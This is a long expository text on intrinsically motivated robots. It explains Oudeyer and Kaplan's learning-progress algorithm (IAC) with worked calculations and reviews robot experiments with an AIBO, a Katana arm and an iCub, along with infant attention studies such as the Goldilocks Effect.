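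The last row of the table shows that the endless reward comes from ignoring rises in error. If rises count as losses, the rewards over a full cycle add up to zero, and a robot that plans far enough ahead has no reason to alternate. Oudeyer and Kaplan count rises as losses in their later descriptions of the fault, and the damage there is more limited. A robot that looks only one step ahead will still leave any difficult activity for an easy one, because the switch brings more reward than learning would. It returns to difficult activities only when a random action takes it there, then leaves again. Oudeyer and colleagues (2007) describe this behaviour as unstable, with the robot concentrating on sudden shifts between activities instead of the activities themselves.

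The fault follows from the definition, and the 2004 paper that introduced IAC argues that it exists without running the older system. Kaplan and Oudeyer's review, *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation* (2007), adds that anyone who implements the reward on a robot quickly finds it to be "nonsense".

### Three groups of curious systems

In 2007 Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner sorted earlier systems into three groups. All the systems have a world model and a second learner that predicts the world model's errors, but the groups differ in how they use those predictions.

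| Group | What attracts the robot | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Error maximization | The largest expected error | It stays with noise and with anything else it cannot learn |
| Progress maximization | The largest expected fall in error compared with the recent past, whatever the robot was doing then | It earns rewards by switching from hard activities to easy ones |
| Progress among similar situations | The largest fall in error in situations of the same kind | It needs a way to tell which situations are of the same kind |

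Kaplan and Oudeyer's own system of 2003 belongs to progress maximization, and IAC to progress among similar situations.

Oudeyer and Kaplan changed their minds about Schmidhuber's 1991 system. *The Playground Experiment* uses only two groups, leaving out the one for similar situations, and puts his system with their own from 2003. It also claims that such systems had run only in deterministic worlds without noise. Neither the grouping nor the claim fits the 1991 paper, which compares estimates for the same input in a partly random world. In their 2007 classification, they moved Schmidhuber's system to the group for similar situations and acknowledged that it sped up learning even where part of the world was pure noise.

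### How similar is similar enough?

The strictest method is to keep a separate record of prediction errors for every combination of sensor readings and action. This works in a small grid world, but a robot with continuous sensors never gets exactly the same readings twice, so each record would contain only one error and couldn't show progress.

The 2007 review considers a looser rule that pools all situations within a small distance of one another. This handles sensor noise but causes a problem for learners that need only one example to predict the same situation well the next time, because their progress within a small neighbourhood ends after a few attempts. A robot that squashed a plastic toy on the floor to hear the noise would soon learn to predict that noise and lose interest before trying to squash the toy on the sofa or against a wall.

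The categories therefore have to be wide enough to include something like "squashing toys on surfaces", but not so wide that they group bumping into walls with standing still. An engineer could list such categories for one robot in one room, but not for a robot meant to go on to activities nobody had foreseen. That robot begins with only a stream of numbers from its sensors and motors. IAC makes it divide the space of possible sensor and motor values into categories itself as it gathers experience.

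### Memory, cuts and experts

Let S(t) be the robot's sensor readings at time t, and SM(t) those readings together with its motor settings. After each action, the robot stores SM(t) and the readings that followed, S(t+1), as an example. At first all examples belong to one region. Whenever any region reaches 250 examples, the robot splits it in two.

To split a region, the robot picks one sensor or motor channel and a cutting value. Examples below the value go into one new region and examples above it into the other. Out of all possible cuts, the robot takes the one that minimizes

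n₁V₁ + n₂V₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples on the two sides, and V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the outcomes S(t+1) on each side. Since variance is the average squared distance from the mean, each product is the sum of squared distances on that side.

Suppose a region contained six examples of a robot pushing a toy, with one motor channel for force and one sensor for how far the toy moved.

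| Force | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of the toy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

A cut between 0.3 and 0.6 leaves three zeros on one side, which contribute nothing, and 5, 6 and 7 on the other, which contribute 1 + 0 + 1, for a total of 2. Moving the cut one example to the left gives 29, and moving it one example to the right gives 19.25. The robot therefore separates pushes too weak to move the toy from pushes that move it, without being told that this distinction matters.

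This rule groups situations by their outcomes, not by how well the robot can learn them. If a random activity and a learnable one produce outcomes with the same average, a cut between them does not reduce the total, so the robot may leave them together for a long time. In *Curiosity, intrinsic motivation and information seeking in the self-organization of cognitive development*, Oudeyer mentions a later version, from 2009, in which the robot chooses the cut that maximizes the difference in predictability between the two sides.

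Each region has its own predictor, which Oudeyer and Kaplan call an expert. In their experiments, the expert uses the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the stored example most like the present situation and predicts the same outcome. Other learners, such as neural networks, would also work. After a split, each new region gets a fresh expert, trained on the examples that fall within it. A single predictor could cover the whole space, with errors recorded separately for each region, but Oudeyer and colleagues preferred separate experts because a single learner tends to forget old activities as it learns new ones.

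The cuts also save computing time. To find the right expert, the robot runs a short series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single channel, and the expert then searches at most 250 examples. The 2007 paper estimates that with 3 million stored examples, about 34 days of a robot's experience, a prediction takes around 17 comparisons and 250 distance calculations, or a few milliseconds on a personal computer of the time. With 20 numbers per example, the stored examples need about 230 megabytes of memory.

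### From a list of errors to a reward

Every time a region's expert makes a prediction for an action that the robot then carries out, the robot adds the squared error to that region's list:

e(t+1) = ‖S(t+1) − prediction‖²

Here t counts only the predictions made in this region, so two consecutive entries may be far apart in time, with many other activities in between.

The robot smooths the list by averaging the latest error with the θ errors before it:

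⟨e(t+1)⟩ = [e(t+1) + e(t) + … + e(t+1−θ)] / (θ + 1)

Learning progress is the negative of the change in this average over the last τ entries:

L(t+1) = −[⟨e(t+1)⟩ − ⟨e(t+1−τ)⟩]

Oudeyer and colleagues typically set θ to 25 and τ to 15, so each average covers 26 errors. The two averages overlap, because one starts only 15 entries before the other. Eleven errors occur in both and cancel out. What remains is

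L = (sum of the oldest 15 errors − sum of the latest 15 errors) / 26

taken over the last 41 entries of the list.

The robot uses this number to choose its actions:

1. It lists the actions open to it. If there are infinitely many, as with continuous motor settings, it draws a sample.
2. For each candidate, it combines the action with the current sensor readings and finds the region to which this combination belongs.
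3. It takes the latest value of L in that region as the reward to expect.
4. It carries out the action with the highest expected reward. With a fixed probability, typically 0.35, it acts at random instead.
5. It measures the outcome, stores the new example and its error, and recalculates L for that region.

The robot needs the random actions because it recalculates a region's progress only when it goes there. If a region has shown no progress so far, or predictions there have become worse by chance, its value of L does not change until a random action brings the robot back.

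Oudeyer and Kaplan varied the settings considerably. The first version, in 2004, also split regions at 250 examples, but it averaged over 150 errors and compared averages 150 errors apart. Each comparison needed about 300 errors, more than any region could collect before it split. This version acted at random a tenth of the time. *The Playground Experiment* split regions at 50 examples and used random actions a fifth of the time.

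### One region by hand

Suppose a region's error starts at 0.60 and falls by 0.01 at each visit, so that the 41st error is 0.20. The average of the latest 26 errors is 0.325. Fifteen visits earlier, the average was 0.475. Progress is the difference, 0.15, which is 15 times the improvement per visit.

Now let the expert stop improving, so that the error remains at 0.20.

| Further visits | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
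|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current error | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Learning progress L | 0.150 | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.021 | 0 |

The reward continues for almost 40 visits after learning has ended, because the old errors take that long to leave the comparison. Schmidhuber's confidence module causes a similar delay. In practice the robot may leave sooner if another region shows more progress.

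With separate lists, the robot can no longer get reward by switching between activities. If bumping into walls and standing still belong to different regions, the list for bumping into walls contains errors of about 0.8 and the list for standing still contains errors of about 0.1. The errors don't fall in either list, so L is about zero in both regions, and the robot chooses the region where L is 0.15. When the robot in front of the television closes its eyes, it compares its error with its error the last time its eyes were closed.

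This depends on the splits having separated the activities, which they have not done at the start. When a region splits, both new regions inherit the old one's list of errors so the robot can calculate their progress at once. That list may mix different activities. Suppose the old region contained equal numbers of errors of 0.8 and 0.1, averaging 0.45, and the split separates them perfectly. The easy region now adds errors of 0.1 to a list that averages 0.45. After 15 visits its progress is (15 × 0.45 − 15 × 0.1)/26, or about 0.20, even if its expert has learned nothing. The hard region appears to get worse by the same amount. Both effects disappear once 41 new errors have replaced the inherited ones.

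The switching fault therefore still occurs for a while after each split. In the first simulation in the 2007 paper, the error curve fell sharply in one new region after the first split and rose in the other. Mixed lists would produce this pattern, though real learning may well explain part of the fall. The effect may help a new robot by sending it to the easier region first. But just after a split, the reward measures the difference between two activities more than improvement in either.

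### The objections to the 1991 formula

Oudeyer and colleagues describe Schmidhuber's 1991 reward as the robot's prediction error for a situation before experiencing it minus its error for the same situation afterwards. They object that this works only for a slow learner. A nearest-neighbour learner stores the situation with its outcome and predicts that outcome the next time. Its error falls to zero after one experience, even if the outcome was random, so it would earn a large reward for memorizing noise. They also object that comparing errors just before and just after a single experience is sensitive to chance.

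Schmidhuber's published formula is less vulnerable than this, because it compares the confidence module's estimates, which change slowly. A world model that memorized one frame of television snow would still fail on the next frame. Its errors would stay high, the module's estimate would hardly change, and the agent would get almost no reward. So the confidence module has to learn slowly, as Schmidhuber himself pointed out, but the world model can learn at any speed. The objection does apply to a simpler design that retests the world model on the example it has just stored.

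Chance affects each reward in the 1991 system, but much of its effect cancels out over time because the confidence module averages over past errors and Q-learning averages over past rewards. IAC also averages, over 26 errors at once. The two systems smooth the signal in different places and by different amounts, and neither removes the effect of chance completely.

Oudeyer and colleagues have a stronger point about continuous worlds. Schmidhuber suggested that a neural network could serve as the confidence module and apply its estimates to similar situations. Learning progress changes quickly and differs from place to place, so the network might generalize too widely, for example by expecting progress where the robot has already learned everything. Schmidhuber had tested his system only in a world of separate states, where two situations were either identical or different. IAC sets explicit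 but crude limits on generalization by applying everything the robot learns about progress throughout a region and nowhere outside it.

### Same data or same region

From 2006 on, Schmidhuber set out a general rule that compares an old model with a new one on the same data, the agent's whole history. IAC tests one model, as it changes, on successive data from the same region. Its robot also stores its history, but uses it to make predictions and never tests an old expert against a new one.

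The difference matters when the data themselves become easier or harder. Write E(old, new) for the error of the old model on the new data, and the other combinations likewise. IAC's progress splits into two parts:

E(old, old) − E(new, new) = [E(old, old) − E(old, new)] + [E(old, new) − E(new, new)]

The first bracket is the change in difficulty, and the second is the improvement in the model. Suppose the old model has an error of 0.50 on the old data and would have had 0.35 on the new data, while the new model has 0.30 on the new data. IAC measures progress as 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, but 0.15 of this comes from easier examples. Comparing both models on the new data would give 0.05, which is the part due to learning.

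Switching between activities is an extreme case of a change in difficulty. Regions reduce the problem by keeping the data in each list similar, but they can't eliminate it, because a region that covers many surfaces and toys will contain both easy and hard cases.

IAC has a simpler way than Schmidhuber's rule to avoid rewarding memorized noise. The robot records each error before the expert has stored the example, so every error comes from a prediction about something new. An expert that has memorized 200 frames of television snow predicts the next frame no better, so its region shows no lasting progress. Schmidhuber's rule has to count the bits in the model, which is much harder for a robot with continuous sensors than calculating a difference between two averages, as IAC does.

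IAC would penalize forgetting later than Schmidhuber's rule does, because it would detect the damage only when the robot returned to the affected region. This delay is another reason to use separate experts.

Schmidhuber's 1991 system resembles IAC more than his general rule does. The system's confidence module also tracks the successive errors of one changing model, but for a given input instead of a region. In the example with the red and blue boxes, each box was in effect a region that the designer had defined in advance. IAC mainly added a procedure for defining the regions and an explicit record of the errors in each.

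### One step ahead

The mathematical goal in the 2007 paper is to maximize the usual discounted return, but the robot maximizes only the reward it expects at the next step. It uses the progress it last measured in the region as its estimate of that reward, and does not estimate how much remains to be learned there. The 2003 system looked further ahead than IAC, simulating several steps.

Oudeyer and colleagues used a simple method for choosing actions so that they could study the measure of progress. They feared that a more complex method would add its own biases, especially in how it handled delayed rewards. They note that a full reinforcement learning method such as Q-learning could use the same reward.

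Planning is also difficult in practice because the situations in which a robot makes the most progress change over time. In *Intrinsically motivated machines*, Kaplan and Oudeyer call the situations that offer the most progress at a given time "progress niches". These depend on the robot's body, sensors and past learning as well as its surroundings, and they disappear as the robot learns. Kaplan and Oudeyer argue in their 2007 review that slow reinforcement learning methods are poorly suited to such temporary rewards, since a plan may be out of date before the robot has learned to follow it.

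How well this shortcut works depends on the setting. Looking one step ahead is enough for a robot that sits within reach of its toys, because it can start any activity with a single action. But if the robot had to cross a room to reach them, it would get no reward for setting out.

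## What did robots driven by learning progress do?

Oudeyer, Kaplan and their colleagues tried IAC on simulated robots and then on an AIBO surrounded by toys. Schmidhuber's group later gave related rewards to a robot arm and a humanoid. Most of these robots moved from easier activities to harder ones without following a schedule. Few experiments compared the robot with one given a different reward, so it is often unclear how much the learning-progress reward contributed to this progression.

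### A toy that responds to sound

For a simulation in their 2007 paper, Oudeyer and colleagues decided in advance which parts of the robot's world it could learn. The robot was a box on two wheels that shared a room with a toy. At each step it set three numbers, the speeds of its wheels and the frequency of a sound, and predicted its distance from the toy. The range of frequencies had three parts of about equal size:

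- Random sounds made the toy move about at random, so the robot could not predict the distance.
- Easy sounds made the toy jump to the robot. The distance was then always zero, apart from noise.
- Hard sounds made the toy stop. The distance then depended on the wheel speeds, in a way that was complicated but learnable.

For the first 250 actions, the robot had a single region and made all sounds equally often. It then split that region at a frequency of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, which separated the easy sounds almost exactly from the rest, and from then on it made mostly easy sounds. Its random actions still added examples of the others, and eventually it had enough to separate the hard sounds from the random ones. Its error on the random sounds rose and then levelled off. Once its error on the easy sounds was close to zero, it switched to the hard sounds and began to divide that region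 by wheel speed.

The theory predicts this order, and the robot avoided the random sounds throughout. But in a typical run it left the easy sounds only after about 3,000 actions, although the correct prediction for an easy sound never changed. Oudeyer and colleagues attributed the delay to noise. Errors inherited at the first split may have helped draw the robot to the easy sounds, but they cannot explain why it stayed so long.

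The set-up also suited IAC, because the three kinds of sound differed in one motor channel and IAC cuts along one channel at a time. If the toy had responded to some combination of pitch and wheel speed, IAC would have needed many more cuts to separate the learnable part from the random part.

Oudeyer and colleagues then compared IAC with random choice and with error maximization. Every 100 actions they froze the robot's learning and tested its predictions for hard sounds only. Random choice was ahead for about the first 3,000 actions. A third of its sounds were hard, while the IAC robot was still making easy sounds and the error-maximizing robot also spent its time where there was little to learn. Once the IAC robot switched to hard sounds, it soon overtook random choice. Over 100 runs, its error levelled off after an average of 4,583 actions, about 2.6 times as fast as random choice, which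 took 11,980. Its final error was about 0.09, compared with 0.096 for random choice. With so many runs the difference is probably real, but it is smaller than the standard deviation between IAC runs (0.009).

Extra practice with hard sounds may not be the only reason for the faster learning. An IAC robot that switched after 3,000 actions would have made roughly 1,600 hard sounds by action 4,583. A robot choosing at random would have made about 4,000 by action 11,980. If these rough counts are right, the IAC robot also learned more from each hard sound, perhaps because it chose more useful wheel speeds.

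The paper reports averages only for IAC and random choice, so its claim that IAC is faster than error maximization is supported only by the curves from a typical run. It also gives two rates of random action, 35% in the description of the algorithm and 15% in this comparison. The lower rate fits the results better, because the robot made hard sounds 85% of the time after the switch, and with 35% random actions it could not have exceeded about 77%.

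### An AIBO on a play mat

The simulation allowed only one change of activity, from easy sounds to hard ones. Oudeyer and colleagues designed the Playground Experiment to see whether a physical robot would make several such changes. They put an AIBO on a baby's play mat with one toy that it could bite and another that it could hit ("bash") with a front leg. The robot could not walk. It set five numbers for each action: two for the direction of its head, two for the strength and angle of a bash, and one for how deeply it crouched to bite. It could leave out the bash, the bite or both.

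The robot predicted three sensor readings, each either 0 or 1. The first showed whether the robot could see a toy, which it recognized by a black-and-white tag. The second showed whether there was something in its mouth. The third, from an infrared sensor on its head, showed whether something was swinging in front of it. Because this sensor was on its head, the robot had to look at the hanging toy while hitting it to detect a successful bash. A person walking past could also set off the infrared sensor.

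Each action took about a second, and the robot waited for everything to come to rest before it acted again, so the result of an action did not depend on earlier actions. Oudeyer and colleagues chose this arrangement so that the robot could learn in a reasonable time and would not need to plan for delayed rewards. A run still took most of a day.

In the run that the 2007 paper describes in detail, the robot concentrated on one activity after another:

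1. At first it performed all kinds of action equally often. It seldom had a toy in view and almost never bit or bashed one.
2. It stopped biting and bashing, and only moved its head.
3. It bit in all directions.
4. It bashed in all directions.
5. It looked around the edges of one toy, so that the toy moved in and out of view.
6. It bit the toy that it could bite, often successfully, and returned to this a little later.
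7. It bashed the hanging toy, again often successfully.

After the random phase, the robot took up looking, then biting, then bashing. This is an order of increasing complexity, since looking requires the robot to set two numbers, biting three and bashing four. The robot also tried biting and bashing in general before it applied them to the right toys.

*The Playground Experiment*, the first report by Oudeyer and colleagues, describes a similar run in five phases and compares the robot with one that acts at random. During some periods of the last phase, the AIBO matched the right action to the right toy 30 times as often as random choice did. This shows that the robot was not finding the toys by luck, though it could still have failed most of the time, because random choice makes such matches extremely rarely.

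### Two hundred runs in a model of the play mat

The real robot's runs differed in their details, and each took too long for Oudeyer and colleagues to collect statistics. They therefore recorded several thousand of the robot's actions and their results, fitted a regression model that predicted the sensor readings after any action, and ran IAC 200 times in this model. They could do this because the play mat returned to the same state after each action. But a regression model normally gives the same output for the same input, so the simulated play mat may have been less noisy than the real one.

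For each run, Oudeyer and colleagues plotted how often the robot performed each kind of action and looked for peaks above a set height and width. In the full sequence they expected, looking peaked first, biting at random peaked before biting the right toy, and bashing at random peaked before bashing the right toy for that action.

| Result | Share of the 200 runs |
|---|---|
| Full expected sequence | 34% |
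| The same sequence without the requirement about looking | a majority |
| A focus on biting before a focus on bashing | a large majority |
| A period of frequent successful biting | 100% |
| A period of frequent successful bashing | 78% |

So the expected sequence was absent from about two thirds of the runs. In one run, the robot concentrated on bashing before biting. In another, it bashed the right toy very early, before concentrating on anything else.

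Oudeyer and colleagues call 34% high, given how many sequences are possible. If each of the five kinds of peak occurred exactly once, in random order, 5% of runs would match. But real runs have more than five peaks, and each extra peak is another chance to match the sequence, so the true chance level is probably above 5%. The paper reports no control condition that could show how many of the 200 runs would match by chance.

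A better control than random choice would be a robot that builds the same regions but picks one at random and stays there for a while. Random choice is inadequate because it produces flat curves with no sequence to examine. The robot that stays in a region would also produce peaks. It would probably bite in all directions before it bit the right toy, because IAC starts with broad regions and divides them later, so a region for biting has to exist before one for biting while facing that toy. Part of the sequence may therefore come from how IAC builds its regions, whatever reward the robot uses to choose among them.

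The robot's successes with the toy are stronger evidence than the sequence of its behaviors. No one rewarded it for biting or bashing the toy, and it would rarely do either if it chose its actions at random. Yet in every run it spent some time biting the toy repeatedly.

### A second robot that answers

In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) added sound and another robot to the play mat. The learning AIBO now set seven numbers for each action, including the pitch and length of a sound. It predicted five, including the pitch and length of any sound it heard. The other AIBO, which they called the "adult", imitated the learner's sounds at a lower pitch, but only if the learner was facing it. The adult was too far away for the learner to bite or bash.

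Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a typical run, which lasted about half a day. After a random phase, the robot practised one kind of action at a time. It bit in all directions, looked around, made sounds in all directions, bit again and then bashed. Next it bit and bashed the right toys. Finally it concentrated on making sounds while facing the adult, which then answered. Most other runs also went from acting on the wrong objects to acting on the right ones and then to vocal exchanges, but Oudeyer and Kaplan give no counts.

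In this run, the robot concentrated on biting before it concentrated on looking, even though biting needs an extra setting. The number of settings an activity needs is therefore only a rough guide to when the robot will make the most progress on it.

Oudeyer and Kaplan say the vocal exchanges came last because the robot took longer to learn to predict them. The sensors relevant to biting and bashing had only two possible values, but when the robot made a sound, it had to predict a pitch and a length on continuous scales. Once it could predict the results of biting and bashing, it could make more progress on the vocal exchanges.

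The scales of the sensors may also have mattered. The robot recorded silence as −1 and any sound as a value between 0 and 1, for both pitch and length. If it expected silence and heard a reply with both values at 0.5, its squared error would be 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, compared with 1 for failing to predict a successful bite. Learning when the adult would reply could therefore reduce the error more, and so give the robot a larger reward, than learning when a bite would succeed. A different code for silence would have changed the relative rewards without making the exchanges easier or harder to learn.

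Oudeyer and Kaplan acknowledge that they designed the robot's body and surroundings to make communication special for a robot with this reward. They call the experiment a metaphor and a tool for thought rather than a model of child development. They argue that a robot can take up vocal exchange without a motive specific to communication. The experiment shows that this is possible, but it does not show a lasting preference for vocal exchange. The robot only had to learn when the adult would answer and how the reply would differ from its own sound. Under IAC's rule, the reward would have disappeared once the robot could predict both.

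### An arm that stacks blocks

Unlike the AIBO, a robot learning to stack blocks needs to plan, because it can't find out what happens when it places a block on a stack of two until it has built that stack. In *Learning Skills from Play* (2012), Ngo, Luciw and colleagues studied this problem using a Katana robot arm with four wooden cubes and an overhead camera. The arm repeatedly picked up a block, placed it somewhere and predicted whether it would stay there or fall.

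The program described each placement by two numbers. One was the height of the stack underneath. The other was the amount of support, which it measured by checking five points around the intended position and counting how many lay within the outline of the blocks below. A separate linear predictor for each height estimated whether the block would be stable. The reward was the reduction in this predictor's uncertainty:

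r = η_before − η_after, where η = √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here x is a list of numbers that encodes the type of placement. The matrix A summarizes all the placements the arm has tried at that height, and grows with each one. A planning method then computed which sequence of placements would bring the most reward.

The reward depends on what the arm has tried, not on what happened, because neither x nor A contains the outcome. With the settings that Ngo and colleagues used in simulation, the reward is 0.60 for the first placement at a new height, 0.18 for the second and 0.10 for the third. These values are the same whether the block always stands, always falls or does either at random. Much like a count of visits, the reward measures how much this kind of predictor can be expected to improve with more data. Because the reward shrinks with repetition, the arm will not repeat an unpredictable placement forever,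 but it has no way to favour a learnable placement over a random one.

Ngo and colleagues report a single run of 56 placements on the real arm, and they had to restart the run once after an action failed. The arm first put blocks on the table, then on single blocks, and then on stacks of two when there was little left to learn from single blocks. It learned sensible estimates of stability for most placements, but its estimate for one well-supported placement on a stack of two was wrong because the camera had trouble with the green block.

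They also simulated a version with eight blocks and averaged the results over three trials. In the long run, the curious agent predicted better than both an agent that acted at random and an agent that tried every possible placement once and then acted at random, although the second of these was ahead early on. Three trials are too few to show how reliable the difference is.

A follow-up, *Confidence-based progress-driven self-generated goals for skill acquisition in developmental robots* (Ngo, Luciw and colleagues, 2013), replaced this reward with a yes-or-no test that does take the outcomes into account. A placement passed if the arm was still unsure whether the block would stand or fall, and if its uncertainty was above a minimum. If any placement within reach passed, the arm tried it at once. Otherwise, it planned how to rearrange the blocks so that it could reach a placement that passed.

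This agent spent most of its effort on placements where the block was about as likely to stand as to fall. Ngo and colleagues describe these placements as close to noise, but also as the most informative for finding the boundary between stable and unstable ones. The minimum level of uncertainty eventually made the agent stop. IAC's wheeled robot instead avoided the sounds whose effects were random. Agents driven by learning progress can thus behave very differently around noise, depending on how their designers estimate progress.

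The new simulation again had eight blocks, with 21 kinds of placement at each height, and compared four methods over ten runs. The new test produced the best predictions overall. Rewarding uncertainty directly did worse, and random choice did worst. But random choice ended with the best predictions for the two lowest heights, because its stacks kept falling and it continued to collect most of its data near the table. The curious agent stopped collecting data there once it was confident enough, so it did not correct its remaining errors.

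Ngo and colleagues also found that planning less often reduced performance slightly. They warn of a larger problem that other researchers had observed in agents that learn quickly. The expected progress may be gone before the agent has changed its plans, and the agent then explores no better than at random. The Katana experiments avoided this with a fast planner and a very small set of states and actions.

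The follow-up reports one run of 30 placements on the real arm. Towards the end, the arm concentrated on placing blocks on stacks of two with partial support, where the outcome was least certain.

### A humanoid that explores its own postures

In *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* (2014), Frank, Leitner and colleagues applied curiosity to the whole-body movements of the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. They criticized the AIBO experiments for relying on ready-made behaviours, frequent random actions and immediate reward. More generally, they objected that earlier curious robots were either very simple or chose from a small set of prepared movements.

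Their program represented the iCub's possible postures by a set of sample postures and treated any real posture as the nearest sample. Each action was an attempt to move to a neighbouring sample. For a robot with n joints, each sample had 2ⁿ neighbours, or 16 for four joints. A control program pulled the robot towards the target like a spring and pushed it away from obstacles, its own body and its joint limits, so the robot could end up somewhere other than its target.

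The agent controlled the real iCub and learned how likely each movement was to end in each posture. Its reward was information gain, which Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had proposed for small simulated worlds in 1995. The agent learned a compact model of large regions of its possible postures. According to Frank and colleagues, it also showed interest in its physical limits and in objects around it. This fits information gain's bias towards actions with uncertain results, since a movement that runs into a table or a joint limit can end in several ways.

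Varun Kompella and colleagues, also in Schmidhuber's group, rewarded improvement in perception. In their 2011 system, which Ngo and colleagues describe briefly, a robot could only turn one arm joint left or right. Several predictors each predicted a different feature of what the robot sensed, and the reward was the expected decrease in their errors. A later system rewarded progress in learning new features from raw camera images, and the robot could then use those features to learn skills. This system needed fewer hand-made sensors than the AIBO and the Katana did.

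### What the designers supplied

These robots' designers had already reduced the problem to a few choices and a few predictions. None of the robots started from raw camera images and separate motor commands, which is roughly what an infant's nervous system starts from.

| Robot | What it chose | What it predicted | What people prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wheeled robot | 3 numbers | Distance to the toy | A toy with three fixed responses to sound |
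| AIBO with toys | 5 numbers | 3 yes-or-no readings | Movements for biting and bashing, tags on toys, a pause after each action |
| AIBO with "adult" | 7 numbers | 5 readings | The same, plus a robot that imitates sounds |
| Katana arm | A stack height and one of 6 levels of support | Whether the block stays | Picking and placing, block detection, a memory for hidden blocks, a person to prevent collisions |
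| iCub | A neighbouring posture | The resulting posture | Sample postures and automatic avoidance of obstacles |

Some of this preparation was necessary for practical reasons. The Katana's gripper could not sense when it was pressing against something, so a person sometimes moved a block to stop the arm from damaging itself. Oudeyer and colleagues say they deliberately chose simple sensors and movements. They leave open how a robot could compare progress between activities that need different kinds of representation.

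The preparation matters more for the claim that stages of development organize themselves. In *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process*, Oudeyer and Smith (2016) look back on the play-mat experiments and write that structured development appeared in every run, and that its stage-like order could be mistaken for the result of internal maturation. They also stress that individual runs can reverse stages or take a different course altogether, which they attribute to chance and small physical differences.

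In one sense, the order in which the AIBO took up its activities did organize itself. No one programmed the robot to look before it bit, or to bite before it bashed, and no one rewarded it for reaching a toy. But its designers had already separated the activities and made them learnable. They gave it three activities that needed two, three and four settings, and only two toys, each of which responded to one of the activities. With those movements on that mat, the robot had few other ways to make progress.

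The stages also depend partly on the observer. In a footnote to *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer and colleagues say they divided the robot's development into five phases themselves, to simplify the explanation. The analysis of the 200 simulated runs used fixed rules for detecting peaks instead, and by that stricter standard the full sequence appeared in only a third of the runs.

The Katana's progress from the table to single blocks to stacks of two is even weaker evidence about the reward, because physics imposes much of that order. An arm cannot place a block on a stack of two before it has put one block on another, whatever reward it follows. The AIBO could have bashed the hanging toy with its first action, so the order on the play mat needs another explanation. To test whether learning progress explains it, the designers could make biting harder to predict than bashing and leave everything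 else unchanged. A robot that follows progress should then usually turn to bashing first.

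## Do infants and adults explore in the same way?

The designers of the play-mat robots offered them as models of how children develop, and some later simulations reproduce the order in which infants acquire abilities. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a simulation by Moulin-Frier and others in which a learner used its own learning progress to guide its exploration of a model of the human vocal tract. It first learned to produce voice, then to vary unarticulated sounds, and finally to form simple syllables, much as infants do. But a similar order is weak evidence of a similar motive, since syllables are harder than crude sounds for any learner. In stronger tests, infants or adults decide when to stop attending to something and what to try next, and researchers check whether those decisions depend on their learning progress.

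### What the hypothesis predicts

According to the learning-progress hypothesis, the brain constantly tries to predict what will happen next, and people pursue activities in which their predictions are improving because the improvement is itself rewarding. In most earlier theories, curiosity leads to learning, but learning has no effect on curiosity. Oudeyer and colleagues propose a loop in which learning something also makes a person more curious about it. Under this hypothesis, people don't have to track their own progress, because a game's score or a teacher can supply the same information.

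Suppose someone now guesses correctly 75% of the time in each of two games. In the first game, the rate was 60% a while ago, and in the second it has long been 75%. The learning-progress hypothesis predicts that they will prefer the first game, because their guesses have improved. A preference for medium difficulty would not favor either game, since both are now equally hard for them. Novelty seeking would lead them to whichever game they have played less, even if its outcomes are random.

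### When infants look away

*The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012) tested whether infants prefer events of medium predictability. In the first experiment, 42 infants aged 7 to 8 months each watched a series of boxes on a screen. Each box opened repeatedly to reveal either a toy or nothing, and the probability of a toy varied from box to box. A box stayed on the screen until the infant looked away for a full second, up to a maximum of one minute.

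A simple statistical model estimated how surprising each event should be. It counted how often each outcome had occurred, starting each count at one. After four toys in a row, it gave another toy a probability of 5/6 and an empty box a probability of 1/6. Kidd and colleagues measured surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability, which comes to 0.26 bits for the toy and 2.6 bits for the empty box.

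Infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away when its surprisal was about 1.25 bits, a probability of 42%. The effect was small and only just significant (p = 0.049), but it was larger in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes at once. *The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention* reports the same pattern for sounds in infants of the same age.

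These results fit the learning-progress hypothesis, but a preference for medium surprise would explain them equally well. The two accounts differ for a box that contains the toy half the time. Each opening carries about 1 bit of surprise however long the infant watches, so an infant who prefers medium surprise should keep watching, while one who follows learning progress should lose interest after learning how often the toy appears. Kidd and colleagues did not compare the two accounts directly. Their analysis did include the model's remaining uncertainty about the toy's frequency, which is closer than surprise to how much was left to learn, but it had no significant effect in either experiment.

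Francesco Poli and others came closer to measuring learning in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (2020). A follow-up, *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025), describes the task. Eight-month-olds saw a shape appear in the centre of a screen and then in one of the four quarters. In each sequence of up to 15 trials, the shape reappeared in one particular quarter 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. A model learner began by giving each quarter a probability of 25% and updated these estimates after every trial. The information gain was the KL divergence between the new estimates and the old. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had proposed this as one of the rewards for artificial agents in 1995.

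*Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* gives the formula. The calculation below shows how information gain differs from surprise, assuming that the shape appeared in the same quarter on each of the first seven trials.

| Trial | Surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.078 |
| Eighth, same quarter | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Eighth, another quarter | 3.5 | 0.041 |

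An unexpected eighth trial is much more surprising than the first but changes the model's estimates only about half as much.

In the 2020 study, information gain predicted infants' looking better than surprise or predictability did, and infants tended to look away once there was little left to learn from a sequence. De Boer and colleagues repeated the analysis with 60 infants, some of them from the original study. Infants again looked longer when information gain was higher, and surprise again had no significant effect on looking time. But infants also looked longer when the sequence was less predictable, which the original study had not found.

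This is the best evidence that infants attend to what they can learn from, but it has two limits. First, every sequence favoured one quarter, so the infants never had to choose between something learnable and something unlearnable. Second, information gain differs from a fall in prediction error. When the shape appears in an unexpected quarter, information gain is high even though the infant's latest prediction was badly wrong. An agent like IAC would record that trial as negative progress.

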